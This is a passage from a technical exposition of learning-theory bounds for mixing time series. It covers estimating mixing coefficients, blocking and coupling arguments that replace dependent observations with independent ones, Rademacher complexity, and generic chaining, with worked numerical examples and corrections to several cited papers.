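Later work removes the smoothness conditions but estimates only sums of the mixing coefficients. *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (Khaleghi and Lugosi, 2021) shows how to estimate $\sum_l\alpha(l)$ and $\sum_l\beta(l)$ consistently from a single path of any real-valued stationary ergodic series. If the series is not mixing, the estimates diverge to infinity. The paper leaves open whether the same is possible for $\phi$. The difficulty is that $\phi$ is defined by conditioning on past events that may be arbitrarily rare.

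Yao settled the question in August 2026 with an estimator that converges to $\sum_l\phi(l)$ with probability one, including when the sum is infinite. The estimator compares the frequency of future events overall with their frequency after each past event, on a grid of cells that becomes finer as the path grows. It ignores past events whose observed frequency is below a cutoff that falls towards zero as the grid becomes finer. If the sum is finite, the inequality $\alpha\le\phi$ controls the sampling errors. The lower bound needs only that averages converge, which follows from ergodicity.

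These are limit theorems, and no estimator can provide a guarantee at a fixed sample size that holds for all ergodic series. Suppose the path consists of 10,000 labels, all $+1$. A constant series produces this path with certainty, and all its mixing coefficients are zero. The chain with $q=10^{-6}$ produces it with probability about 0.495, and its $\beta$ coefficients sum to about 250,000. Any estimator returns the same number in both cases because it sees the same path, so applying a mixing bound to a finite sample requires an assumption about the speed of decay that does not come from the data.

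## Replacing dependent observations with independent ones

Suppose that $\beta(l)$ decays at least as fast as a known rate, for example $\beta(l)\le 0.9^{l}$. The Gaussian autoregression with coefficient 0.9 satisfies this bound, and its $\beta(l)$ is about a third of the bound at long lags. One way to extend the benchmark proof to such a series is to replace the dependent observations with independent ones, apply the proof to those, and add the error caused by the replacement.

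### Blocking

Replacing dependent blocks of observations with independent ones goes back to Sergei Bernstein in 1927. *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences* (Yu, 1994) used this method to obtain bounds that hold over a whole class of functions. The method divides the series into $2n$ consecutive blocks of length $M$, so that $T=2nM$, and keeps the odd-numbered blocks, $G_1,\dots,G_n$. Each kept block is separated from the next by $M$ discarded observations. The method then replaces the kept blocks with independent blocks $\tilde G_1,\dots,\tilde G_n$, where each $\tilde G_i$ has the same distribution as $G_i$. This removes the dependence between blocks but preserves the dependence within each block.

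Yu's lemma bounds the effect of this exchange. For every function $h$ of the $n$ blocks with values between 0 and 1,

$$\bigl|\mathbb E\,h(G_1,\dots,G_n)-\mathbb E\,h(\tilde G_1,\dots,\tilde G_n)\bigr|\le (n-1)\,\beta(M).$$

If the values of $h$ lie in an interval of length $B$, the right-hand side is multiplied by $B$. For example, let $h$ be the product of two fair coin tosses with values $\pm1$. Its expectation is 1 if the second toss is a copy of the first, and 0 if the tosses are independent. Here $\beta=1/2$ and $B=2$, so the bound is 1, which equals the difference between the expectations. Replacing $B$ with the largest absolute value of $h$, which is 1, would give 1/2, which is too small.

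The proof replaces one block at a time, starting with the last. It first replaces $G_n$ with a block $\tilde G_n$ that has the same distribution but is independent of the other blocks. This changes the joint distribution by at most $\beta(M)$ in total variation, so the expectation of $h$ changes by at most $\beta(M)$. The proof then replaces $G_{n-1}$. Because $\tilde G_n$ is independent of everything else, we can hold it fixed and repeat the argument, which adds at most another $\beta(M)$. After $n-1$ replacements all the blocks are independent, so $G_1$ does not have to be replaced.

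To bound the error of the ERM, let $h$ equal 1 if the largest gap between the risk and the average loss on the kept blocks exceeds $s$, and 0 otherwise. This $h$ lies between 0 and 1 even when the loss is unbounded, so the lemma also covers unbounded losses when the aim is to bound a probability. The size of the class does not affect the error from replacing dependent blocks with independent ones.

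The discarded blocks are not wasted. The average loss over the whole series is the mean of the averages over the odd and the even blocks, so if its gap exceeds $s$, the gap for at least one of the two halves does too. Barrera and Gobet (2021), in *Generalization bounds for nonparametric regression with β−mixing samples*, prove this step for any way of partitioning the sample. Applying the lemma to each half gives a total error of $2(n-1)\beta(M)$. The average loss on an independent block is a single observation between 0 and $B$, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with $n$ in place of $T$. For a class of $N$ predictors, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

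$$\sup_{\theta\in\Theta}|R_T(\theta)-R(\theta)|\le B\sqrt{\frac{\log(4N/\delta')}{2n}},\qquad \delta'=\delta-2(n-1)\beta(M),$$

provided that $\delta'$ is positive.

With $\beta(l)=0.9^{l}$, $T=10{,}000$ and $M=85$, there are 118 blocks, the last one a little short, so each half has 59. Since $\beta(85)\approx0.00013$, replacing the dependent blocks with independent ones changes a probability by at most $58\times0.00013\approx0.0075$ for each half. For a thousand predictors with losses between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 0.31 with 95% probability, and the bound on the excess risk is 0.63, compared with 0.046 for independent data.

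| Block length $M$ | Kept blocks $n$ | Substitution error $(n-1)\beta(M)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.51 |
| 85 | 59 | 0.0075 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.0013 |
| 150 | 33 | 0.000004 |

A much smaller error requires only moderately longer blocks under geometric decay, but much longer ones under polynomial decay. If $\beta(l)=l^{-2}$, an error of 0.0075 requires a block length of 87, nearly the same as before. An error of $10^{-5}$ requires a length of about 750, which leaves six or seven blocks, whereas geometric decay requires a length of 143 and leaves 35 blocks.

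### Why 59 and not 526

Judging by the variance of the mean, 10,000 observations from this autoregression appeared to be worth about 526 independent ones ($10{,}000/19$). The figure of 59 is about $10{,}000/170$.

The number 19 is the sum of the correlations, and most of it comes from the first twenty or thirty lags. The block length has to meet a stricter requirement, because all 58 replacements together must change a probability by less than one percent. It takes about 85 steps for $0.9^{l}$ to become small enough for this. Each kept block also needs a spacer of the same length, so the two together take up 170 steps.

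Hoeffding's inequality then counts each block as one observation, because it uses only the range of the block average. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) points out that dividing the sample size by the block length describes the worst case, in which the series repeats every data point $M$ times. The autoregression is far from that case. If a single observation has variance $v$, the mean of 85 consecutive observations has variance $0.199\,v$, so a block is worth about five independent observations and 59 blocks are worth 297. The other half of the series supplies another 297. The sum exceeds 526 because it ignores the correlation between neighbouring blocks.

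Bernstein's inequality can use this information because it contains the variance. Suppose the block averages have variance $\sigma^2$ and exceed their mean by at most $b$. Then, except with probability $e^{-x}$, the average of $n$ independent ones exceeds its mean by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2x}{n}}+\frac{bx}{3n}.$$

A label of $\pm1$ that switches sign with probability 0.05 at each step is a bounded example whose correlations are also $0.9^{l}$. With 59 independent blocks and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the deviation by 0.32 and Bernstein's bounds it by 0.16.

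This calculation applies to a single function. Ziemann and colleagues warn that when the aim is a fast rate, a plain union bound over the class reintroduces the factor $M$. They avoid this only for the squared loss and under further conditions on the class.

### Yu's rate for slowly mixing series

Variance also explains the rate in Yu's paper. Yu shows that if the mixing coefficients decay slightly faster than $l^{-s}$, the largest gap between frequencies and probabilities over a class with finite VC dimension is of order

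$$T^{-s/(1+s)} .$$

The result covers both $\beta$-mixing and $\phi$-mixing series. For $s=1$ the rate is $T^{-1/2}$, as for independent data, and for $s=1/2$ it is $T^{-1/3}$. The formula cannot extend to $s>1$, because it would then give a faster rate than is possible with independent data.

A rough calculation for a single bounded function recovers the exponent in Yu's rate when $s<1$. The exchange error $n\beta(M)$ starts to become small when $M^{s}$ is about $n$. Because $T=2nM$, this makes $n$ of order $T^{s/(1+s)}$. The covariance at lag $l$ is at most a constant times $l^{-s}$, so the mean of a block has variance of order $M^{-s}$, which is about $1/n$. Averaging $n$ independent blocks reduces the variance to order $1/n^2$ and the error to order $1/n$, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would give an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. With a million observations and $s=1/2$, there are on the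 order of 100 blocks, so the error is of order 0.01 rather than the 0.1 from Hoeffding's inequality.

### Coupling

Yu's lemma compares two distributions. Coupling instead builds the independent observations alongside the original ones, so that one can compare them value by value.

The basic result is a lemma that Henry Berbee proved in 1979. Let $V$ be the past and $W$ a later observation or block. If some additional randomness is available, there is a $W^*$ that has the same distribution as $W$, is independent of $V$, and satisfies

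$$\mathbb P(W\neq W^*)=\beta(V,W),$$

where $\beta(V,W)$ is the mixing coefficient between the two.

When there are densities, we can construct $W^*$ by comparing the density of $W$ given the past $V$ with its unconditional density. We keep $W^*=W$ as often as the overlap of the two densities permits, and otherwise draw $W^*$ from the part of the unconditional density outside the overlap. $W^*$ then has the unconditional distribution whatever the past was, so it is independent of $V$. Given the past, the probability that $W^*\neq W$ is the total variation distance between the two densities, and the average of this distance over all pasts is $\beta(V,W)$. In the example of a coin that is tossed once and its result recorded for ever, $W^*$ is a fresh toss, which differs from the old one half the time.

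Barrera and Gobet extend the lemma to a sequence by copying its members one at a time, starting from the last. Each new copy is independent of the earlier originals and of the copies already made, and those copies do not increase the mixing coefficient. Applying this construction to the kept blocks gives independent blocks that all equal the originals except with probability at most $(n-1)\beta(M)$. Yu's lemma follows because the value of $h$ can change only if some block differs from its original.

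Merlevède and Peligrad (2002), in *On the Coupling of Dependent Random Variables and Applications*, bound the distance between an observation and its copy, not the probability that they differ. Let $d$ be a distance between observations, $z$ a fixed reference point, and $r$ and $s$ positive numbers. In the form that Amorino and colleagues use, each member $Z_i$ of a sequence has a copy $Z_i^*$ with

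$$\mathbb E\,d(Z_i,Z_i^*)^r\le 2^{r+2}\,\beta_i^{\,s/(r+s)}\,\bigl(\mathbb E\,d(Z_i,z)^{r+s}\bigr)^{r/(r+s)},$$

where $\beta_i$ is the mixing coefficient between $Z_i$ and the members before it. The copies are independent of one another.

For $r+s\ge1$, Berbee's lemma gives the same inequality with a smaller constant. The distance is zero unless $Z_i$ and $Z_i^*$ differ, which happens with probability $\beta_i$. Hölder's inequality bounds the contribution of that event by a power of $\beta_i$ times a moment of the distance. The power is closer to 1 when the data have more moments. With $r=s=2$, the mean squared distance is at most $16\sqrt{\beta_i}$ times the square root of a fourth moment. Amorino and colleagues also state a sharper version that uses the whole tail of the distance. For sub-Gaussian distances, it replaces $\sqrt{\beta_i}$ with a multiple of $\beta_i\log(1/\beta_i)$. Their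 regression bound uses the version with $r=s=2$.

### Interleaved subsequences

Amorino and colleagues apply the coupling to spaced subsequences instead of blocks. They choose a spacing $M$ and assign the observations in turn to $M$ subsequences. With $T=12$ and $M=3$, the subsequences contain observations 1, 4, 7, 10, then 2, 5, 8, 11, and then 3, 6, 9, 12. Each has about $n=T/M$ members, and successive members are $M$ steps apart. They then couple each subsequence to a sequence of mutually independent copies, though copies from different subsequences may still be dependent.

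The average loss on the data equals the average loss on the copies plus the average difference between the two losses. The average loss on the copies is large only if it is large in at least one of the $M$ subsequences, so results for $n$ independent observations apply, with the failure probability multiplied by $M$.

The second part requires continuity. Amorino and colleagues assume that replacing an observation by its copy changes the losses of all predictors, in expected supremum, by no more than

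$$\bigl(\mathbb E\,d(Z_t,Z_t^*)^r\bigr)^{1/r}.$$

Markov's inequality then bounds the probability that the average difference within one subsequence exceeds $\varepsilon$ by

$$\frac{8C}{\varepsilon}\,\beta(M)^{s/(r(r+s))},$$

where $C$ bounds the moment of order $r+s$ of the distance. For the squared loss they take $r=s=2$, and the exponent is $1/4$. They multiply this probability by $M$ as well, to allow for all the subsequences. That factor seems unnecessary, because Markov's inequality applies equally well to the difference averaged over all $T$ observations. A wider spacing reduces the coupling error but leaves fewer observations in each subsequence. The paper's remarks state this trade-off the wrong way round for the mixing term, which is small when $n$ is small.

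Barrera and Gobet use the same interleaving with Berbee's exact copies. With probability at least $1 - T\beta(M)$, every copy equals its original, so the average difference is zero for every predictor. This step requires no moment or continuity assumptions, although the bound for the independent copies may still require a tail condition.

The table applies all three methods to $\beta(l)=0.9^{l}$ and $T=10{,}000$, with a total substitution error of about 0.015. For the last row, $C=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

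| Method | What the exchange needs from the loss | Substitution error | $M$ | Independent units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating blocks | nothing, for probabilities | $2(n-1)\beta(M)$ | 85 | 59 blocks |
| Interleaving with exact copies | nothing, for probabilities | $T\beta(M)$ | 128 | 78 observations |
| Interleaving with nearby copies | continuity and moments | $8CM\beta(M)^{1/4}/\varepsilon$ | about 570 | 17 observations |

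Blocking needs a shorter spacing than exact interleaving because it requires about 118 replacements instead of 10,000. Interleaving needs no spacers, but its bound must cover 128 subsequences, compared with two halves for blocking. For a thousand predictors, these differences nearly cancel, and the bounds on the gap are 0.31 and 0.32. Blocking also has the advantage that block averages retain the variance reduction that Bernstein's inequality can use, whereas the union bound over subsequences ignores any averaging between them.

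The nearby copies do worst, and dropping the extra factor $M$ would only raise 17 to about 30. The nearby copies also leave an error of up to $\varepsilon$ in the average loss. The exact copies are therefore better for data that are $\beta$-mixing at this speed, and they need fewer assumptions.

When exact copies are impossible, close ones are more useful. In the coin autoregression, where $\beta(l)=1$ at every lag, a copy independent of the past almost never equals the original, but the restarted series that gave $\tau(l)$ also gives close copies. If we take every twentieth value and restart the series from a fresh uniform value 20 steps before each, the copies are independent and differ from the originals by only about $3\times10^{-7}$ on average. Dedecker and Prieur, in *Coupling for τ-dependent sequences and applications*, show that for real-valued variables the smallest possible mean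 distance between the original and a copy independent of the past is the coefficient $\tau$. The inequality of Merlevède and Peligrad, in the form given above, does not improve when the copies are close, because its right-hand side contains $\beta$.

### Why $\alpha$-mixing is not enough

Replacing the dependent blocks with independent ones must roughly preserve the probability that some predictor in the class has a large gap between its empirical and expected risk. This event depends on all the blocks jointly. A small $\beta$ limits how much the replacement can change the probability of such an event, but a small $\alpha$ does not.

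The change can be large even when $\alpha$ is small, as the following example shows. Let the past consist of 20 fair bits and a fair sign $a=\pm1$, and let the future consist of 20 new fair bits and a sign $b$. Count the positions at which both strings of bits have a 1. If the count is even, set $b=a$, and otherwise set $b=-a$. The norm of the matrix of these parities bounds $\alpha$ by $2^{-10}/4\approx0.00024$, so the probability that a past event and a future event both occur is always within about 0.00024 of the product of their probabilities. But the rule linking $a$, $b$ and the bits always holds in the data, and it holds only half the time if we replace the future with an independent copy, so $\beta=1/2$.

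Dehling (1983), in *A Note on a Theorem of Berkes and Philipp*, uses pairs with small $\alpha$ and large $\beta$ to build an $\alpha$-mixing sequence that no independent sequence with the same marginal distributions can approximate. The distance between the originals and their independent copies does not even go to zero in probability. He places each possible outcome in a different coordinate direction of an infinite-dimensional space, so any two different outcomes are at least a fixed distance apart. A copy close to its original must therefore equal it, and the large $\beta$ rules this out.

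In a finite-dimensional space, a bounded region has room for only a limited number of points that far apart. István Berkes and Walter Philipp proved in 1979 that an approximation by independent variables exists in such a space under $\alpha$-mixing. *Some remarks on coupling of dependent random variables* (Peligrad, 2002) uses mixing coefficients to bound the mean distance between a random vector and its independent counterpart, and applies the result to a uniform law of large numbers. So $\alpha$-mixing can provide nearby copies, but not the exact ones that make the exchange valid for every event. Blocks also make the dimension large. A block of 85 pairs $(U_{t-1},U_t)$, written out in full, has 170 coordinates.

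For a finite class, one can avoid replacing dependent observations with independent ones. Barrera and Gobet cite a Bernstein-type inequality from 2009 that holds for a single bounded function when $\alpha(l)$ decays exponentially, and a union bound extends it to finitely many predictors.

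## Bounding the error of every predictor at once

For a class of $N$ predictors, the bound from independent blocks contains $\log N$, because the union bound adds a separate failure probability for each predictor. Applying the union bound to an infinite class requires a finite grid of predictors. Neighbouring points of a fine grid have almost the same error, so counting each one separately makes the bound looser than necessary. Rademacher complexity and chaining both use this similarity.

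### Fitting random signs

Take $n$ independent observations and let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss of $f_\theta$ on the $i$-th. As in McDonald and Shalizi's bound, let $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$ be independent random signs. The empirical Rademacher complexity of the class is

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_n=\mathbb E_\xi\,\sup_{\theta\in\Theta}\Bigl|\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\Bigr|,$$

where the expectation runs over the signs only. Its average over samples is the Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n$. The signs are pure noise, so this quantity measures how well the class can fit noise. A thousand nearly identical predictors hardly raise it above its value for one of them.

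For the linear functions $\theta'x$ with $\|\theta\|\le A$ and inputs of length at most 1, the supremum equals $2A/n$ times the length of the vector $\sum_i\xi_ix_i$. The complexity is therefore at most $2A/\sqrt n$, whatever the dimension $d$ of $x$. Applying a bounded loss with bounded slope to the predictions changes the constants but does not introduce $d$. A covering-number bound for the same class would contain $d$.

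Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, extended bounds of this kind to stationary $\beta$-mixing series. They cut the series into $2n$ blocks of length $M$, as Yu does. For losses between 0 and $B$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $\theta$ satisfies

$$R(\theta)\le R_T(\theta)+\mathfrak R_n+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta')}{2n}},\qquad \delta'=\delta-2(n-1)\beta(M),$$

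provided that $\delta'$ is positive. The empirical risk uses all $T$ observations. The complexity is that of $n$ independent draws from the stationary distribution, one for each kept block. The square root covers the chance that the sample is unusual, and the difference between $\delta$ and $\delta'$ pays for replacing the dependent blocks with independent ones.

Once the blocks are independent, the proof follows the standard route. Changing one block changes the largest gap by at most $B/n$, so by McDiarmid's inequality, the gap is close to its mean with high probability. To bound the mean, the proof introduces a second, independent set of blocks and randomly swaps each block with its counterpart. This swap was invalid for the repeated coin toss, but here it leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Swapping yields the Rademacher complexity of block averages, which is at most $\mathfrak R_n$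 because the supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema. This last step loses any gain from averaging within blocks, so a block of 85 observations again counts as one observation.

In a second version of the bound, Mohri and Rostamizadeh replace $\mathfrak R_n$ with the empirical complexity of $n$ observations, one from each kept block, spaced $2M$ steps apart. The forecaster can approximate this complexity from the data by drawing a set of random signs, searching for the predictor whose losses correlate most strongly with them, and averaging the result over several draws. Each search is an optimisation problem comparable to empirical risk minimisation. The square-root term becomes $3B\sqrt{\log(4/\delta')/(2n)}$, with $\delta'=\delta-4(n-1)\beta(M)$, where the mixing coefficient $\beta(M)$ must still be assumed.

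The computable version gives a much looser bound for short or strongly dependent series. With $\beta(l)=0.9^l$, $T=10{,}000$, $M=85$ and $B=1$, the square-root term is 0.19 in the first version and 0.64 in the computable one, excluding the complexity term.

Both versions need bounded losses. Jiang (2009), in *On Uniform Deviations of General Empirical Risks*, removes this restriction by cutting off the loss at a level $C$ and accounting for the rest separately. For a stationary series and a single predictor with loss $\ell_t$, the probability that the average loss differs from its mean by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

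$$2M\exp\Bigl(-\frac{T\varepsilon^2}{288M^2C^2}\Bigr)+\frac6\varepsilon\,\mathbb E\bigl|\mathbb E[\ell_t\mid\text{past up to }t-M]-\mathbb E\,\ell_t\bigr|+\frac{15}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb E\,|\ell_t|\,1\{|\ell_t|>C\},$$

whenever this sum is at most 1. The proof writes the truncated sum as $M$ martingales plus a remainder, by conditioning on the past one step, two steps and up to $M$ steps back.

The middle term can be small without any mixing. In the coin autoregression $V_t=\tfrac12(V_{t-1}+C_t)$, with $\ell_t=V_t$, the expectation in that term is $2^{-M}/4$. The drawback is that the exponent contains $T/M^2$, whereas blocking gives $T/M$. Jiang then covers the parameter set with small pieces and applies a union bound, which multiplies all three terms by the number of pieces. The terms for dependence and for the tail must therefore also be exponentially small. In an example with absolute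 loss and a moving average whose weights decay exponentially, the largest gap is at most $T^{-1/2+c}$ for any small $c>0$, except with probability exponentially small in a power of $T$.

### Chaining

The grid argument for independent data gave a gap of order $\sqrt{p\log T/T}$ for $p$ parameters. The logarithm arose because the grid had to be fine enough to make the variation between its points negligible, and the whole error had to be bounded at each of its many points. Chaining bounds the whole error at only one reference point and elsewhere bounds the small differences between neighbouring points.

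Write $\Delta(\theta)=R_T(\theta)-R(\theta)$ for the gap at $\theta$, and suppose that there is a distance $d$ for which

$$\mathbb P\bigl(|\Delta(\theta)-\Delta(\theta')|>u\,d(\theta,\theta')\bigr)\le 2e^{-u^2}.$$

If the observations are independent and the loss changes by at most $L\|\theta-\theta'\|$, Hoeffding's inequality gives this with $d(\theta,\theta')=L\|\theta-\theta'\|\sqrt{2/T}$.

Choose a single starting point $\Theta_0=\{\theta_0\}$ and then finer and finer sets of representatives $\Theta_1,\Theta_2,\dots$, where $\Theta_k$ has at most $2^{2^k}$ points. Let $\pi_k(\theta)$ be the point of $\Theta_k$ closest to $\theta$. If the approximations converge to $\theta$, the gap can be written as a telescoping sum,

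$$\Delta(\theta)-\Delta(\theta_0)=\sum_{k\ge1}\bigl[\Delta(\pi_k(\theta))-\Delta(\pi_{k-1}(\theta))\bigr].$$

Each bracket is a link of the chain. Although there are infinitely many $\theta$, level $k$ has at most $2^{2^k}\cdot2^{2^{k-1}}\le2^{2^{k+1}}$ different links. Allow each of them a deviation of $u\,2^{k/2}$ times its length. The probability that any link at level $k$ exceeds its allowance is then at most

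$$2\cdot2^{2^{k+1}}e^{-u^22^k}=2\exp\bigl(-2^k(u^2-2\log2)\bigr).$$

For $u=2$, these probabilities add up to about 0.011 over all levels. Outside this event every link stays within its allowance, and the triangle inequality gives

$$\sup_\theta|\Delta(\theta)-\Delta(\theta_0)|\le(1+\sqrt2)\,u\,\sup_\theta\sum_{k\ge0}2^{k/2}d(\theta,\Theta_k).$$

The logarithm of the number of links doubles from one level to the next, so the allowance per unit of length grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$. The sum over levels stays finite if the links shorten by a fixed factor greater than $\sqrt2$ at each level.

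Optimising over the representatives gives Talagrand's functional,

$$\gamma_\alpha(\Theta)=\inf_{(\Theta_k)}\ \sup_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \sum_{k\ge0}2^{k/\alpha}d(\theta,\Theta_k).$$

The case above has $\alpha=2$. Heavier tails require larger allowances, which correspond to a smaller $\alpha$. The method is called generic chaining, and Michel Talagrand received the 2024 Abel Prize partly for it.

An older and simpler choice is to take for $\Theta_k$ the centres of the most economical covering with $2^{2^k}$ balls. It leads to Dudley's entropy integral. As Dirksen (2013), in *Tail bounds via generic chaining*, recalls,

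$$\gamma_\alpha(\Theta)\le c_\alpha\int_0^\infty\bigl(\log N(\varepsilon)\bigr)^{1/\alpha}d\varepsilon,$$

where $N(\varepsilon)$ is the covering number and $c_\alpha$ depends only on $\alpha$. The integral takes the worst $\theta$ separately at every level. Talagrand's functional takes the worst $\theta$ for the whole sum, so the representatives can be dense where the set is complicated and sparse elsewhere. The functional can therefore be much smaller than the integral. For Gaussian processes $\gamma_2$ is also a lower bound on the expected supremum, up to a constant.

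Amorino and colleagues also prove the integral bound, but the constant in their statement is inverted. Their proof shows that $(\log2)^{1/\alpha}(1-2^{-1/\alpha})$ times the sum is at most the integral, so this number belongs in the denominator. For example, five points at distance 1 from one another have $\gamma_1=3$, but the printed formula gives an upper bound of 0.56. The corrected formula gives 4.6. The correction does not change the orders of magnitude in their results.

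For $p$ parameters in a ball of radius $A$, with the Euclidean distance, the covering number is at most $(3A/\varepsilon)^p$ up to $\varepsilon=A$ and 1 beyond. The integrals are then

$$\int_0^A\sqrt{p\log(3A/\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon\approx1.42\,A\sqrt p,\qquad\int_0^A p\log(3A/\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon\approx2.10\,A\,p,$$

so $\gamma_2$ is at most of order $\sqrt p$ and $\gamma_1$ at most of order $p$. The levels of the chain show why. With $2^{2^k}$ balls one can reach a radius of about $3A\cdot2^{-2^k/p}$. While $2^k$ is smaller than $p$, adding points barely reduces the radius, and once $2^k$ is well above $p$ the radius collapses. The largest terms of the sum are those with $2^k$ near $p$, and they are of order $p^{1/\alpha}A$. Rao (2025), in *Towards a Banach Space Chernoff Bound for Markov Chains via Chaining Arguments*, derives the order of $\gamma_1$ in this way.

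For independent data with bounded losses, the gap is now of order $\sqrt{p/T}$, without the logarithm. This improves the rate, but not the value of the bound at realistic sample sizes. With $p=10$ and $T=10{,}000$, the argument above with $u=2$ gives about $0.91\,LA$, while the single grid gives about $0.15\,LA$ if the losses have range $2LA$. Dirksen estimates a constant of up to 86 for the sub-Gaussian case, without trying to optimise it.

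Squared losses are usually sub-exponential. An average of $n$ independent sub-exponential differences exceeds a constant times $(\sqrt{x/n}+x/n)\,d(\theta,\theta')$ with probability of order $e^{-x}$. *Random projection with linear equalities and inequalities*, a 2026 paper with a short introduction to generic chaining, calls this a mixed-tail increment condition. At level $k$ the chain needs $x$ proportional to $2^k$, so the two parts of the deviation grow like $2^{k/2}/\sqrt n$ and $2^k/n$. Summing over levels produces

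$$\frac{\gamma_2(\Theta)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\gamma_1(\Theta)}{n}.$$

Of these steps, only the tail bound for a single difference uses independence. Dirksen points this out and uses it to derive a uniform version of the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality for martingales. For a time series, one can therefore either replace the observations with independent copies and chain on the copies, or prove a tail bound for dependent data and chain on the data themselves.

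### Chaining on independent copies

Amorino and colleagues take the first option. Let $g_\theta(Z_t)$ be the loss of $\theta$ on the observation $Z_t=(X_t,Y_t)$. Their main theorem has two conditions.

The increment condition requires that, for some distance $d$ on $\Theta$ and some $\alpha>0$, the difference $g_\theta(Z_t)-g_{\theta'}(Z_t)$, minus its mean, is sub-Weibull of order $\alpha$ with scale at most $C_\Theta\,d(\theta,\theta')$. At one reference point $\theta_0$, the loss minus its mean must have scale at most $C_\Theta$.

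The coupling condition is the continuity assumption used earlier for the interleaved subsequences. When a copy $Z_t^*$ replaces $Z_t$, the expected supremum over $\Theta$ of the change in the losses must be at most $(\mathbb E\,d_Z(Z_t,Z_t^*)^r)^{1/r}$, for some distance $d_Z$ and some $r\ge1$. The distance from $Z_t$ to some fixed point must also have an $L^{r+s}$ norm below $C_Z$ for some $s>0$. The observation space must be complete and separable under $d_Z$, as a closed subset of $\mathbb R^{d+1}$ is under the usual distances.

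Now take any whole number $n$ from 1 to $T$, any $\varepsilon_1\ge2$ and any $\varepsilon_2>0$, and write the two complexity terms as

$$\kappa_2=\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_1}{n}}\,\bigl(1+\gamma_2(\Theta)\bigr),\qquad \kappa_\alpha=\frac{\varepsilon_1^{1/\alpha}}{n^{\min(1/\alpha,\,1)}}\,\bigl(1+\gamma_\alpha(\Theta)\bigr).$$

The theorem states that the largest gap between risk and empirical risk over the class is smaller than $C_\alpha C_\Theta(\kappa_2+\kappa_\alpha)+C_Z\varepsilon_2$, except with probability at most

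$$5\,\frac Tn\,e^{-\varepsilon_1}+8\,\frac Tn\,\frac1{\varepsilon_2}\,\beta\!\left(\Bigl\lfloor\frac T{n+1}\Bigr\rfloor\right)^{s/(r(r+s))}.$$

Here $C_\alpha$ depends only on $\alpha$. The theorem holds for every $T$ and assumes no particular rate of mixing.

The paper gives the exponent of $n$ in the second complexity term as $\max(1/\alpha,1)$, which appears to be a slip for $\min(1/\alpha,1)$. The theorem rests on an inequality for sums of $n$ independent variables, whose second term is of order $n^{\max((\alpha-1)/\alpha,\,0)}\varepsilon^{1/\alpha}$. Dividing by $n$ to get an average leaves a factor of $n^{-\min(1/\alpha,1)}$. A heavy-tailed example confirms the correction. When $\alpha=1/2$, a single observation can exceed $\varepsilon^2$ times its scale with probability of order $e^{-\varepsilon}$, which moves the average by $\varepsilon^2/n$, but the printed exponent would allow only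 $\varepsilon^2/n^2$. Squared loss with sub-Gaussian data has $\alpha=1$, where both exponents equal 1, so the regression results are unaffected.

With $p$ parameters and $\alpha=1$, the two terms are of order $\sqrt{p\varepsilon_1/n}$ and $p\varepsilon_1/n$. The second is larger only if $n$ is smaller than $p\varepsilon_1$, and then neither is small. This conflicts with the remark by Amorino and colleagues that the second term dominates when $\alpha<2$.

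### How the proof works

The proof uses the interleaved subsequences, each with about $n=T/M$ observations, and their independent copies. Within each subsequence, the gap is at most the sum of three parts.

- The average loss of $\theta_0$ on the copies differs from its mean. This involves one function and independent data, and the inequality for sub-Weibull sums controls it except with probability $e\cdot e^{-\varepsilon_1}$.
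- The gap on the copies varies as $\theta$ moves away from $\theta_0$. Chaining controls this variation except with probability $2e^{-\varepsilon_1}$.
- The average loss on the data differs from that on the copies. The coupling condition and Markov's inequality control this part, which contributes the term with $\beta$.

Since $e+2<5$, a union bound over at most $T/n$ subsequences gives the stated probability.

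The chaining step needs one sequence of partitions that works for both $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_\alpha$, but the best partitions for the two may differ. The proof therefore takes a good partition for each from level $k-1$ and intersects their sets. This gives at most $2^{2^{k-1}}\cdot2^{2^{k-1}}=2^{2^k}$ sets, the maximum allowed at level $k$.

The paper's splitting step has a small gap because it requires a whole number $M$ with $T/(n+1)<M\le T/n$, and for some $n$ none exists. For example, when $T=10{,}000$ and $n=150$, the limits are 66.2 and 66.7. Taking $M=66$, which corresponds to $n=151$, repairs the proof, because increasing $n$ only improves the complexity terms and the spacing is still at least $\lfloor T/(n+1)\rfloor$.

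The order of the steps matters more, because the supremum over $\theta$ sits inside the coupling condition and so the dependence term enters the bound only once for the whole class. In Jiang's approach, the union bound multiplies the corresponding term by the number of pieces in the cover. A mixing coefficient that decays only polynomially would be too large after that multiplication, but it can be small enough here.

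The deviation parameter $\varepsilon_1$ multiplies the complexity. If $\varepsilon_1$ is of order $\log n$, which makes the failure probability a power of $1/n$, the leading term for $p$ parameters is $\sqrt{p\log n/n}$. The logarithm that chaining removed is back. This loss is avoidable. Dirksen's inequality for mixed tails adds the deviation to the complexity instead of multiplying them. With probability at least $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$ the supremum is at most a constant times

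$$\frac{\gamma_2(\Theta)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\gamma_1(\Theta)}{n}+\Bigl(\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{n}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\Bigr)\operatorname{diam}(\Theta).$$

Using it in the chaining step for $\alpha=1$ would turn the leading term into $\sqrt{p/n}+\sqrt{\log n/n}$, so the logarithm would no longer matter when there are many parameters.

### Choosing $n$

The theorem holds for every choice of $n$, so the user can pick the one that gives the best bound. A larger $n$ shrinks both complexity terms but narrows the spacing, which raises the mixing term. With $T=10{,}000$, increasing $n$ from 100 to 1,000 reduces the minimum spacing from 99 to 9.

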